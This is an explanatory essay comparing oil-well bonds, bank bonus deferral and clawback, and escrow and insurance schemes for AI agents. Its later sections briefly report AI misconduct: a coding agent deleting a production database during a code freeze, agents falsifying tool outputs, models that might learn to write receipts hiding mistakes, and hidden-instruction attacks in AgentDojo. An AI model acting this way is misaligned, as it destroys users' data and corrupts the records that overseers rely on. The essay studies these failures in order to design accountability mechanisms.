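The 2024 rule raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000, and the minimum for all of an operator's leases in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. It also abolished nationwide bonds, which covered an operator's wells across the country. The average nationwide bond had covered 295 wells at $671 each, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending.

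Even the new minimum bonds can fall short of clean-up costs. Federal leases average about 2.8 productive wells, so a lease bond of $150,000 comes to about $54,000 per well. A statewide bond of $500,000 would pay for about seven average clean-ups, and an operator with 100 wells in the state would have only $5,000 of cover per well.

A single minimum is also crude, because clean-up costs vary a great deal. KUNC's *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (2026) cites estimates from state programmes of about $92,000 to plug a well and restore its site in Colorado, and $5,000 to $7,000 to plug one in Wyoming. For a lease with one cheap well, the $150,000 minimum is far more than the public could lose.

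### The 2026 proposal to restore the old minimums

In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management proposed going back to bonds of $10,000 for a lease and $25,000 for a state. It also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds, with a minimum of $150,000. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), the agency argues that large bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, and that many small operators lack the credit to obtain them because sureties demand high premiums and substantial collateral. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, raises the same concern about the surety market.

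The BLM accepts that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. It plans to make up for this by reviewing every bond at least once every five years and requiring larger bonds from risky operators. For instance, it can require an operator that has left more than half of its wells idle to post a bond for the full liability.

In principle, a bond that depends on the operator's risk is better than a flat minimum, because a financially sound firm pays less than a weak one. But a regulator that waits until most of an operator's wells are idle asks for a large bond when the operator can least afford it and a surety is least willing to provide it. The BLM can deny new leases to an operator that refuses, but this matters little to a firm that is about to close.

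Critics say taxpayers will pay for the wells that operators abandon. Autumn Hanna of Taxpayers for Common Sense told reporters that bonds are a necessary cost of doing business, since every well must eventually be plugged and the only question is who pays.

The BLM estimates that the proposed change would save more money than it would lose. Operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, while the BLM and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million. WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* quotes these estimates in a campaign against the proposal. The BLM also expects 1,440 to 2,400 days of environmental damage from unplugged wells each year, equivalent to about four to seven wells standing unplugged all year, but it puts no dollar value on that damage.

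This would be a small drawback if the estimate is right. The Texas results are a reason to doubt the estimate, because abandonment there fell by about two-thirds when small firms had to hold bonds. But Texas was requiring bonds from firms that had none, whereas federal operators would still need a bond, though a much smaller one.

Many existing federal bonds may never reach the 2024 level. Operators had until June 22, 2026 to increase their statewide bonds, but the BLM issued a rule to postpone that deadline by a year (Bureau of Land Management, *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*). The new deadline matches the one for lease bonds. If the agency restores the old minimums before then, operators that waited will have avoided the increase.

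The public comment period closed on August 24, 2026. In early October the change was still a proposal, and the 2024 minimums remained in the regulations.

New Mexico has moved in the opposite direction on state-owned land. Operators there could previously cover up to several hundred wells with a bond of $10,000 to $25,000. At the end of September 2026, the State Land Office raised the minimum to $150,000, with higher amounts for firms that have failed to deal with spills or broken other rules, as KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports. Industry groups argue that the office has no authority to do this, and the office has asked a court to confirm that it does.

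The new minimum would pay to plug one well, at the office's own figure of at least $100,000 per well. A state legislative committee estimated in 2025 that 1,400 wells already identified for plugging could cost the state $700 million to $1.6 billion, or $500,000 to $1.1 million each.

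## Deferred bonuses and clawback in banks

Banks deal with delayed losses by holding back part of a banker's bonus for several years and cutting it if the business turns out badly. They withhold the money after the banker has done the business, whereas an oil operator puts up its bond before drilling. Many banks deferred bonuses by choice before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Regulators then made deferral compulsory because bankers had collected bonuses on trades and loans that later lost large sums.

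A bonus vests when the employee becomes entitled to it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, distinguishes two ways of taking a bonus away. Under malus, the bank reduces a deferred bonus before it vests, and under clawback, the employee has to return a bonus that has already vested. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) consider malus the more important of the two in practice because money is easier to withhold than to recover.

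### The British and EU rules

British rules apply to "material risk takers", the employees who can seriously affect a bank's risks. They include directors, senior managers and the heads of large business units. Barclays had 1,641 of them in 2017, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025) gives the current minimum periods for deferral and clawback, which both start when the bank awards the bonus.

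| Material risk taker | Deferral | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 4 years | 7 years, extendable to 10 |
| Other | 4 years | 7 years |
| Total pay up to £660,000, with at most 33% as bonus | none | 5 years for any deferred part, 1 year for the rest |

Small banks are exempt from the deferral and clawback rules. Other banks must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. At least half of the bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, so the bonus loses value if the bank does. A bank can extend a senior manager's clawback period to ten years if an investigation is under way.

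Banks have narrower grounds for clawing back a bonus after it vests than for reducing it beforehand. Under the rules in PRA (2025), banks must reduce unvested bonuses if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or serious error, if risk management fails badly, or if the bank or business unit suffers a sharp financial downturn. A downturn alone is not a ground for clawback. A banker whose honest but reckless bet fails in year six may therefore keep the whole bonus, unless the bank can show serious error or a failure of risk management.

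In the EU, the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's bonus, or 60% of a very large one, for four to five years. The minimum is five years for senior management at significant banks. The directive also requires malus or clawback arrangements but sets no fixed clawback period.

### The cut from seven years to four

Britain's rules used to be much stricter than the EU's. Rules announced in 2015 made senior managers wait up to seven years for their deferred pay, with nothing vesting before the third anniversary (CMS Law-Now, 2015). In October 2025, the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reduced the minimum deferral period to four years and allowed vesting in equal steps from the start. The PRA had first proposed five years, but chose four after banks asked for periods closer to those in other countries.

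Under the old minimum, a bank had to defer £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus and could release it in five equal payments from year 3 to year 7. It now has to defer £468,000, which it can release in four equal payments from year 1 to year 4. If a loss came to light after three and a half years, £480,000 would still be unvested under the old rule and £117,000 under the new one.

The PRA defends the change with its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to emerge. In recent years, 70% emerged within four years of the decision that caused them, and less than half within three. More than a fifth emerged during the fourth year, when a bank that releases the money as fast as it can has only a quarter of the deferred bonus left to cut. The remaining 30% emerged after all of it had vested. The analysis includes only outcomes that somebody has discovered, so the true share of late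 ones may be higher.

According to the PRA, other rules make up for the shorter wait. Banks should freeze vesting while they investigate an employee, and they can cut bonuses from other years if the one in question has already vested. Clawback also continues after the employee leaves.

Banks may apply the shorter period to bonuses they awarded before the change. A manager who received a bonus in 2023 and expected the last payment in 2030 could now get it in 2027. A rule change can therefore weaken the threat of losing deferred pay even after a bonus is awarded. Similarly, federal drillers who delayed buying larger bonds may never need them.

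### What waiting reveals and what it costs

Deferring bonuses helps because careful and careless bankers often have similar results at first. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year under a careful manager and a 2% chance under a careless one. After one year, its chances of having survived are 99% and 98%. After ten years, they are about 90% and 82%. A bonus that depends on the bank surviving ten years therefore gives the manager a much stronger reason to be careful than one that depends on it surviving one year.

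Hoffmann and colleagues build their theory on this. A manager decides once, unobserved, how much effort to put into managing risk, and that effort lowers the bank's failure rate from then on. Let S(t) be the chance that the bank survives to time t. They measure what survival reveals about effort a by

I(t) = ∂ log S(t) / ∂a,

the proportional increase in the chance of survival from a little more effort. For the manager to choose a given level of effort, the bonus must satisfy

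(value of the bonus to the manager today) × I(t) = cost to the manager of a little more effort.

The bank can therefore encourage care by paying a larger bonus or by paying it later. But the manager is more impatient than the shareholders, so each year of delay reduces the bonus's value to the manager by more than it reduces the cost to the shareholders.

Suppose a manager discounts at 20% a year, compounded continuously, and shareholders don't discount at all. If the failure rate is constant, I(t) grows in proportion to t. Suppose also that ordinary care requires t, the years of waiting, times the bonus's value to the manager today, in thousands of pounds, to equal 100. The bonus must then be worth 100/t to the manager, and it costs the bank 100/t × e^(0.2t). Both amounts are averages that allow for the chance that the bank fails first and pays nothing.

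| Bonus paid after | Value to manager today | Cost to bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 122.1 |
| 3 years | 33.3 | 60.7 |
| 5 years | 20 | 54.4 |
| 7 years | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| 10 years | 10 | 73.9 |

The bonus costs the bank least if it is paid after five years. Until then, better information reduces the necessary bonus faster than the manager's impatience raises its cost. In general, the bank should wait until the growth rate of I(t), here 1/t, has fallen to the manager's extra impatience, which in this case takes 1/0.2 = 5 years. For a manager who discounts at 10%, the bank should wait ten years.

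### How a compulsory minimum can reduce care

Regulators argue that a minimum deferral period makes managers think further ahead. Hoffmann and colleagues object that shareholders write the contract and can change its other terms when the regulator sets the payment date. In the paper's model, shareholders choose too little care because they expect taxpayers to cover part of the loss if the bank fails. A deferral rule doesn't change that expectation, and affects care only by making some contracts more expensive than others, much as a tax would.

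Suppose the manager in the example could also take greater care, which requires twice the incentive. With a five-year deferral, greater care costs the bank 108.7 instead of 54.4, an extra 54.4. If greater care is worth 56 to the shareholders, they pay for it. If the regulator then requires a deferral of at least seven years, the extra cost rises to 57.9 and the shareholders settle for ordinary care. The longer deferral has made the bank less safe.

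The result can differ if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Suppose the whole package must be worth 50 to the manager today, whichever level of care the bank wants. Without regulation, the bank pays a bonus of 100 after two years (50 × 2) for ordinary care and 200 after four years (50 × 4) for greater care. If a rule forces the bank to pay later than it would like, the bank reduces the bonus and makes up the difference with a fixed salary.

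| Minimum deferral | Cost of ordinary care | Cost of greater care | Extra cost of greater care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 111.3 | 36.7 |
| 4 years | 80.6 | 111.3 | 30.6 |
| 7 years | 93.6 | 137.3 | 43.6 |

The four-year minimum makes ordinary care more expensive but doesn't change the cost of greater care, because the contract for greater care already paid out after four years. Shareholders who gain 33 from greater care now choose it, though they would not have done so without the rule. The seven-year minimum forces the bank to delay both bonuses, and the larger bonus, for greater care, costs more to delay. Shareholders who gain 40 from greater care therefore stop paying for it, though they would have paid without any rule.

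Hoffmann and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. When outside offers determine the manager's pay, a moderate minimum waiting time always increases care. Otherwise, a small increase in the waiting time can raise care, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how quickly information about the manager's effort arrives. A long enough minimum waiting time reduces care in every case.

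The theory doesn't establish whether four or seven years is above or below the threshold for a real bank, because that depends on how impatient managers are and how fast bad decisions come to light. The model also includes only one decision and one kind of bad news, the failure of the whole bank, whereas a trader's bad loans may come to light much sooner.

### Clawback and the move to fixed pay

In the model, adding clawback to a deferral rule changes nothing, because a bank that must wait four years to pay a bonus already gains by making it depend on four years' survival. This result has limited relevance to the British rules because Hoffmann and colleagues set the clawback period equal to the deferral period. British clawback lasts at least three years longer, so it covers some losses that appear after the bonus has vested.

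Fixed pay is the larger gap, because the manager keeps it even if the bank fails. In the example with outside offers, the four-year minimum leads a bank that wants ordinary care to replace half of the package with salary. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that extending clawback to salaries would close this gap. If outside offers fix the value of the package and every part of it depends on the bank's survival, the bank can no longer write a contract that produces low effort. British regulators have considered extending clawback to salaries, but the current rule covers only variable pay.

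Colonnello and colleagues (2018), whom Hoffmann and colleagues cite, found evidence that banks do move pay into salaries, but they studied the EU's cap on bonuses, which gives banks a more direct reason to raise salaries than deferral does. The PRA expects its lighter deferral rules to encourage the reverse, with banks paying more in bonuses and less in salary. If that happens, a larger share of pay will be at risk, though for a shorter time.

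Neither the theory nor the PRA's analysis of when bad outcomes emerge measures whether deferral has made any banker more careful. A researcher would have to compare similar staff under different deferral periods and follow their decisions for long enough to see the losses. The researcher would also have to account for changes in salaries and departures, since a bank may look safer only because its riskiest traders have moved to hedge funds that the rules don't cover.

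Bankers can also get round deferral by changing jobs, because a new employer may compensate them for the deferred pay they lose by leaving. The PRA therefore requires banks to be able to cut these "buy-outs" too.

### Delaying a reward and bringing a cost forward

Deferral works only on someone who values the later payment. To the manager who discounts at 20%, £100 is worth about £45 today if it arrives in four years and £25 if it arrives in seven. To make the possible loss matter to the manager as much as losing £100 today, a bank has to put about £223 at risk for four years, or £406 for seven. The required sum grows quickly with the length of the deferral, but at any discount rate some sum is large enough.

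No deferred sum, however large, will deter an agent with a hard cut-off if it is paid after that cut-off. The agent in the earlier example counts only three steps and chooses between a harmful action worth 10 and a harmless one worth 6. Suppose its employer holds back half of either reward until step 10 and keeps it if damage appears. An agent that counted all eleven steps without discounting would get 5 from the harmful action and 6 from the harmless one, so it would choose the harmless one even if it didn't care about the damage itself. The three-step agent compares 5 with 3 and chooses the harmful one, because the deferred half, like the refunded deposit, arrives too late for it to count.

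Holding back half the bonus reduces the immediate gain from causing harm to 2, from 4, so a smaller charge within the agent's planning horizon would be enough. But deferral alone cannot reverse the agent's choice. Even if the employer held back the whole bonus, the agent would only become indifferent.

An investor who plans further ahead can make the deferred payment matter to the agent by offering to buy it at step 0. Suppose the investor can tell which action the agent took. The investor pays 3 for the held-back half if the action was harmless and nothing if it was harmful, because that claim will be worthless. The short-sighted agent now gets 6 at step 0 from the harmless action and 5 from the harmful one, so it chooses the harmless action. The employer's rule hasn't changed, but the agent now faces the loss at step 0 because the investor's offer reflects the risk of clawback.

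An investor who cannot tell the actions apart has the opposite effect. If both claims sell for the same price, the agent again gains 2 by doing harm. So does an agent that looks eleven steps ahead, because it has sold the deferred pay, which was all it stood to lose. Deferral therefore works only if the employee cannot sell or insure the deferred pay at a price that is the same whether or not they do harm.

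Fees held in escrow for an AI agent's services have the same limitation, unless the agent's owner looks further ahead than the agent does.

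## Escrow and underwriting in the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is a set of rules for holding an AI agent's fee in escrow and insuring the money the agent handles. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed it. Wenyue Hua, the lead author, is not the Hua behind the tax planner. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, writing in a personal capacity. It also includes staff of t54, a startup that publishes the code, and Virtuals, which runs a protocol for trade between agents.

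ARS specifies who holds the money during a job, when the money moves, and who pays if the job fails. It is not designed to make agents more reliable.

### Risking a fee and risking the user's money

Each job has a user and a provider, the business that runs the agent. If the user risks only the fee, as when an agent makes a slide deck, the fee goes into escrow. An evaluator checks the work against the agreement, and then either the provider gets the fee or the user gets it back.

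Escrow is not enough if the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. Refunding a $2 fee does little for a user who has lost $10 in a bad currency trade. For such jobs, ARS adds an underwriter, which estimates the risk, charges the user a premium and may demand collateral from the provider. After a covered failure, the provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to an agreed limit.

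This cover is optional. If the user declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human user signs to accept the whole risk.

### A $10 currency exchange, step by step

In the paper's example, Andy tells his software assistant to have $10 exchanged for Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the provider asks for $2.00, and the assistant agrees. Both sides sign the agreement, and every later step refers to a digital fingerprint of it, so neither side can change the terms. The fee and the $10 are then handled separately.

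| State | What happens | Money that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fee: awaiting escrow | The assistant locks the fee | $2.00 into escrow |
| Fee: in escrow | The provider submits proof of delivery | none |
| Fee: delivered | The fee waits for the evaluator | none |
| Principal: awaiting request | The provider asks for cover | none |
| Principal: under review | The underwriter approves and sets its terms | none |
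| Principal: premium pending | Andy pays the premium | $0.20 to the underwriter |
| Principal: collateral requested | The provider locks its collateral | $1.00 into a vault |
| Principal: approval pending | The assistant signs, and so does Andy or the underwriter | none |
| Principal: releasable | The payment system releases Andy's money | $10.00 to the provider |
| Principal: execution pending | The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt | $10.00 into Canadian dollars |
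| Evaluation | The evaluator accepts the result | $2.00 fee and $1.00 collateral to the provider |
| Closed | The job ends | none |

Two other states deal with problems before the release. In "override pending", Andy decides whether to go ahead without cover. In "cancelled", the provider gets its collateral back, and the agreement determines whether Andy gets his premium back.

If the job succeeds, Andy pays $2.20 in all. If a failure destroys the whole $10 and the policy covers all of it, he gets back the $10 and the fee, and loses only the $0.20 premium. The provider forfeits $1 and earns nothing. The underwriter collects $1.20 and pays out $10, a loss of $8.80. At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs fail this way.

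The collateral would not deter theft. A provider that kept the $10 would forfeit $1 and the $2 fee, so it would end up $7 better off than an honest one unless somebody recovered the money.

Andy pays the premium before the provider decides whether to put up collateral, which also leaves a gap. If the provider refuses and Andy goes ahead anyway, the paper treats him as bearing the full risk. But its formal test for cover requires only the underwriter's approval and Andy's payment, so by that test he is still insured.

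### The simulated market

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the agent handles the user's money. The median job involves about $55, the average failure rate is 15%, and a failure costs the whole sum.

Each user judges a provider, with some error, from 100 past jobs and buys cover if the expected loss, adjusted for risk, exceeds the premium. The provider then decides whether to post the collateral. If it refuses, the user goes ahead uninsured half the time and cancels the job otherwise.

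The underwriter sets the collateral and the premium from its estimate p̂ of the chance of failure. For a job involving M dollars,

collateral D = M / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m)))

premium = p̂ × (M − D) × (1 + λ).

The collateral is half of M when p̂ equals the midpoint m, and s controls how steeply the collateral rises with risk. The loading λ is the underwriter's margin for costs, profit and bad luck. The table applies these formulas to a $100 job with m = 0.20, s = 10, no loading and accurate estimates.

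| Provider's failure rate | Collateral | User's premium | Provider's average loss of collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14.19 | $1.72 | $0.28 |
| 15% | $37.75 | $9.34 | $5.66 |
| 30% | $73.11 | $8.07 | $21.93 |

A user who hires the provider that fails 30% of the time pays a lower premium than one who hires the provider that fails 15% of the time, because the first provider's collateral covers more of the loss. An insured user who looks only at the premium would therefore pick the less reliable provider.

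### The fall in user losses

In the runs that varied the loading while the underwriter estimated every risk perfectly, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs when there was no loading, and their losses fell by 61%. With a loading of 100%, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and losses fell by 24%. Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions* reports this range of 24% to 61% for all the settings tested, but when Hua and colleagues varied the collateral formula instead, the reduction ranged from 16% to 44%.

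These figures leave out the premiums users paid. With a loading of 100%, the user of the 15% provider in the table would pay $18.67 to avoid an average loss of $15, and the simulation would record a loss of zero. People often sensibly pay more than the expected loss for insurance, but this user would have less money on average than without it.

With no loading added to the expected loss in its premium, the underwriter ended the run $1,412 in the red. It stayed solvent with loadings of 10% or more and did best at 60%, with $9,431. Hua and colleagues conclude that a premium equal to the expected loss is too low to cover the largest losses. But with perfect estimates such a premium breaks even on average, so the shortfall may be bad luck in one run. An underwriter still needs a margin or reserves to survive bad luck.

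Collateral also prevented between 12% and 23% of failures across runs with different loadings. Crowdfund Insider misreports this as 15–20% of risky transactions. The failures were prevented because users cancelled jobs when providers refused to post collateral. No provider became more careful, since the simulation fixes each one's failure rate in advance. Some of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded, and none of the paper's four measures counts those.

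### What happens when the underwriter misjudges the risk

Hua and colleagues model the underwriter's mistakes with a false-positive rate fp and a false-negative rate fn. If the true chance of failure is p, the estimate is

p̂ = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp = fp + p(1 − fp − fn).

If a provider fails 2% of the time, a false-positive rate of 10% raises its estimated failure rate to 11.8%, nearly six times its true rate. For a provider that fails 30% of the time, the estimate rises only to 37%. False alarms therefore hurt careful providers most. The difference between any two providers' estimates is the true difference multiplied by 1 − fp − fn, much as the deterrence condition depends on the difference between p and q. If the two error rates add to 1, every provider gets the same estimate.

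Users did best when the underwriter saw almost no risk. With a false-negative rate of 100% and no false positives, it estimated zero risk and charged no premium. Users took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of $67,483. User losses fell by up to 91% in this part of the test, but only because the simulation assumes that a bankrupt underwriter still pays every claim.

Hua and colleagues varied the underwriter's false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 100%. In half of the combinations, the two rates add up to more than 100%, and the underwriter judges dangerous providers to be safer than careful ones. But when the false-positive rate was high, user losses fell by about 53%, whatever the false-negative rate. So a fall in user losses in this simulation is not evidence that the underwriter can tell careful providers from dangerous ones.

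The paper is also inconsistent about how errors in estimating risk affect the number of failures. It gives the largest reduction as about 19%, with accurate estimates, but then reports a reduction of 40–42% when the underwriter overestimates risk.

Hua and colleagues' simulation can show how the rules interact, for example that cheap cover attracts users and can ruin the underwriter. They did not try to match real failure rates, so it can't show how often real agents lose money or whether anyone could price that risk. The paper calls risk modelling the main bottleneck and leaves the choice of pricing model to whoever uses the standard. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes t54's founder, Chandler Fang, calling the paper "the first step".

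### Whose behaviour changes

The provider has the clearest reason to change. In the table, cutting its failure rate from 30% to 15% would save it about $16 of forfeited collateral per $100 job. If the underwriter didn't notice the improvement and kept the collateral at $73, the provider would still save about $11.

But the collateral is a refundable deposit, which deters only a party that looks ahead to the refund. A firm that trades currency will usually look ahead a few days. The premium's effect doesn't depend on looking ahead, but the user pays it. It affects the provider only if users compare premiums and switch providers, and the table shows that this comparison can mislead them.

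Like any bill sent to an agent's owner, the forfeited $73 affects the model's trades only if the provider retrains, replaces or re-instructs the model. If the provider trains it on the evaluator's verdicts, the model will learn whatever gets a job accepted, which may include writing receipts that hide mistakes. The provider could also leave the model unchanged and add a human check before each trade.

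In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) cite ARS and distinguish pricing losses from preventing them. They replayed 1,000 recorded sessions of coding agents and estimated what each would cost an insurer. Accurate premiums left the average of the worst 5% of losses unchanged, while stepping in before risky actions cut it by 72%. The first result follows from the design, because recorded agents can't react to a price. The second relies on assumptions about the size of losses and the effects of stepping in. The distinction still applies to ARS, whose premium pays for a failed trade but does not stop it.

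An underwriter has a reason to insist on such checks, since it pays for losses when they are missing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that this gives insurers a stronger incentive than auditors, who lose little if a system they approved goes wrong. They also warn that past claims quickly become a poor guide because agents change so fast, and recommend basing prices partly on tests of the current system. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents and so has an interest in the argument.

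Shared faults are another problem for the underwriter. The ARS simulation treats failures as independent, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Xu and colleagues show that insuring more jobs does not remove the risk of a shared fault, so the underwriter needs limits, reinsurance or public support.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a September paper on controlling the risk from whole fleets of agents, cites ARS.

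### Harm to people outside the contract

In ARS, only the user can file a claim, and the evaluator applies terms that the user and the provider wrote. Suppose a trading agent makes money for its user by spreading a false rumour about a company. The trade meets those terms, so the provider collects its fee and recovers its collateral, while other investors bear the loss.

The collateral can even encourage harm to outsiders. Suppose a provider puts up $40 on a $100 job and can do the job in two ways. One fails the user 5% of the time and harms nobody else. The other fails 2% of the time but costs outsiders $20 on average. The harmful method saves the provider an average of $1.20 per job in forfeited collateral (3% of $40).

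The user and the provider could extend the agreement to cover outsiders, but this would raise the premium and the collateral without benefiting either of them. The developer and the investors in an AI risk bond have the same reason to define harm narrowly.

The pressure to include outsiders therefore has to come from the law. If victims can sue the provider, it has a reason to buy liability insurance, and the insurer can charge now for damage it may have to pay for later. Trout and colleagues distinguish this cover, for claims by customers or members of the public, from cover for a firm's own losses. However, they estimate that over 90% of insurers' current exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention nor price the risk, so a provider with such a policy pays the same premium however dangerous its agent is.

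The premium on even a well-priced liability policy reflects only the claims that victims are likely to bring. An investor who lost $20 may never learn that an agent was responsible, and would be unlikely to sue over so little. For the largest disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover.

### Harm without a price and harm after settlement

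Hua and colleagues acknowledge that defamation, loss of privacy, biased output and psychological harm have no agreed monetary value. The parties could still fix a sum in advance, such as $500 for each confidential record an agent leaks. Under the deterrence condition, such a sum can prevent leaks even if it is well below the harm, but it must match the harm to compensate the victims properly.

Losses that appear late are a problem even when they are purely financial. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as a fee-only job and say the user can lose no more than the fee. But they also warn in their introduction that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes. If a $200 filing causes a $5,000 penalty two years later, the fee will already have left escrow, and refunding it would cover only 4% of the penalty.

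An underwriter that covered the filing for two years would be a long-horizon party, since it would have to price the penalty before the agent filed. But it would look ahead only to the end of its policy. If the policy ends at step 5, damage at step 10 adds nothing to the premium or the collateral, and ARS has no procedure for reopening a closed job.

Longer cover ties up more money. A provider that does 100 jobs a day with $40 of collateral on each needs $4,000 if every job settles within a day, but $2.92 million if claims stay open for two years. The underwriter could waive collateral for providers it trusts, but users would then depend on the underwriter being able to pay two years later, and ARS makes a separate claims reserve optional.

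## Bonds and insurance that pay for an AI agent's side effects

An AI agent can damage things that have little to do with its job. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. Escrow for paid jobs protects the fee, but the fee may be far smaller than such a loss.

Three proposals from 2026 would require the firm behind an agent to put up money to cover this kind of damage. Two would hold the money in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay out when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single party can easily alter it.

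### Paying for what a backup cannot restore

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides an agent's actions into three classes. Reversible actions need no bond because software can undo them. Data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects are excluded because nobody can reliably limit or measure the damage in advance, and they are left to human approval. The bond covers the actions in between, such as deleting too many rows from a database that has a recent backup.

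Before the agent acts, its operator registers a contract for that type of action. The table shows the main terms for the database.

| Term | Database example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Deletions in one named part of the database |
| Recovery | Restoring a snapshot by a deadline |
| Evidence | Signed records of the rows lost and the downtime |
| Payout | A formula based on rows and downtime, up to $1,000 |
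| Collateral | $10,000 |

After a failure, the operator's software first tries to repair the damage, and the bond pays only for what is left. Suppose the formula pays $4 for each lost row and $10 for each minute of downtime. If restoration takes 30 minutes and recovers all but 50 rows, the payout is $500.

The contract pays without a hearing if the company hosting the database signed the evidence and nobody disputes the claim in time. If only the operator's software signed the evidence, the claim goes to an arbitrator. The agent can keep working in the meantime, as long as the bond covers all open claims plus the largest possible payout for the next action.

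### Half the improvement came from refusing actions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated database failures. Across ten sets of runs, it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (give or take 12.6 percentage points) compared with checking permissions and restoring whatever the software could restore. The table details one set-up, in units that correspond roughly to deleted rows.

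| Protection | Harm before recovery | Restored | Paid for | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Ordinary escrow, same payout rule | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Bonded Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Bonded Recourse left 2,530 fewer units of harm uncompensated than permission checks and recovery did. Slightly more than half of that reduction, 1,332 units, came from allowing fewer of the risky actions. The harm figures don't count the useful work lost with those actions. The bond paid for the other 1,198 units, a third of the damage that remained after recovery.

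Ordinary escrow gave the same result, so the blockchain did not reduce harm. The blockchain helps customers who don't trust the operator or an escrow company, since the contract can pay even if the operator refuses.

These results come from a prototype. In a separate test on local copies of three services, the scheme refused 19 of 60 actions because they fell outside the agreed scope. Only the operator's software signed the evidence in that test, so under the scheme's rules any claim would have gone to arbitration. Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran the contracts on Base Sepolia, a test network where the money has no value. They used a mock arbitrator because the real arbitration service doesn't operate there.

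### Records that the provider cannot quietly change

The evidence for a claim is often in the hands of the party that would have to pay. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, try to solve this problem. (Cheng Hua is the third Hua here, after those behind the tax planner and the Agentic Risk Standard.)

Under their scheme, an agent's provider publishes promises that a program can check, for instance that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. The provider sets a payout for each violation, perhaps 0.1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and deposits a reserve of perhaps 1 ETH. A claim then goes through these steps:

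1. Before the agent uses a tool, the provider's software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the planned call. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The call runs only after the user's software has stored the fingerprint.
2. After the call, the software records the result and sends another fingerprint, which also depends on all the earlier records. Every ten records or 30 seconds, it posts a fingerprint on the blockchain as well.
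3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a deposit, at most 30 days after the session ends. The contract sets aside the payout from the reserve.
4. The provider has three days to hand over the full records. An independent verifier checks them against the fingerprints and runs the rule.
5. If the agent broke the rule, or the records are missing or altered, the user receives the payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise the provider keeps the deposit.

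A provider therefore gains nothing by destroying evidence. Hua and colleagues checked this on Base, a working blockchain network. In two of their 16 test claims, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder and the provider had deleted the record before posting any fingerprint. Of these two, only the claim that included the user's stored fingerprint succeeded. The researchers filed all 16 claims themselves, for payouts worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so the test shows that the software works but not how people would behave with larger sums at stake.

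The fingerprints protect a record only after the software has made it. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't tamper with it. The second assumption may not hold for capable agents. In METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If the software recorded a falsified result, checking the fingerprints wouldn't reveal the falsification.

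### How many violations the rules catch

Hua and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads. τ³-bench tests customer-service agents that must follow company policy, and ClawsBench tests agents on office tasks. The last two columns show results after the researchers made the software record more information, such as a user's explicit approval of a change.

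| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught | False alarms | Caught, fuller records | False alarms, fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | 16 of 194 | not tested | not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 1 of 53 | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 51 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 6.7% | 79.8% | 7.4% |

The overall rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where a forbidden recipient or web address usually reveals the attack. The customer-service rate is low because whether an action is a violation often depends on what the user agreed to in conversation, which the original records didn't include.

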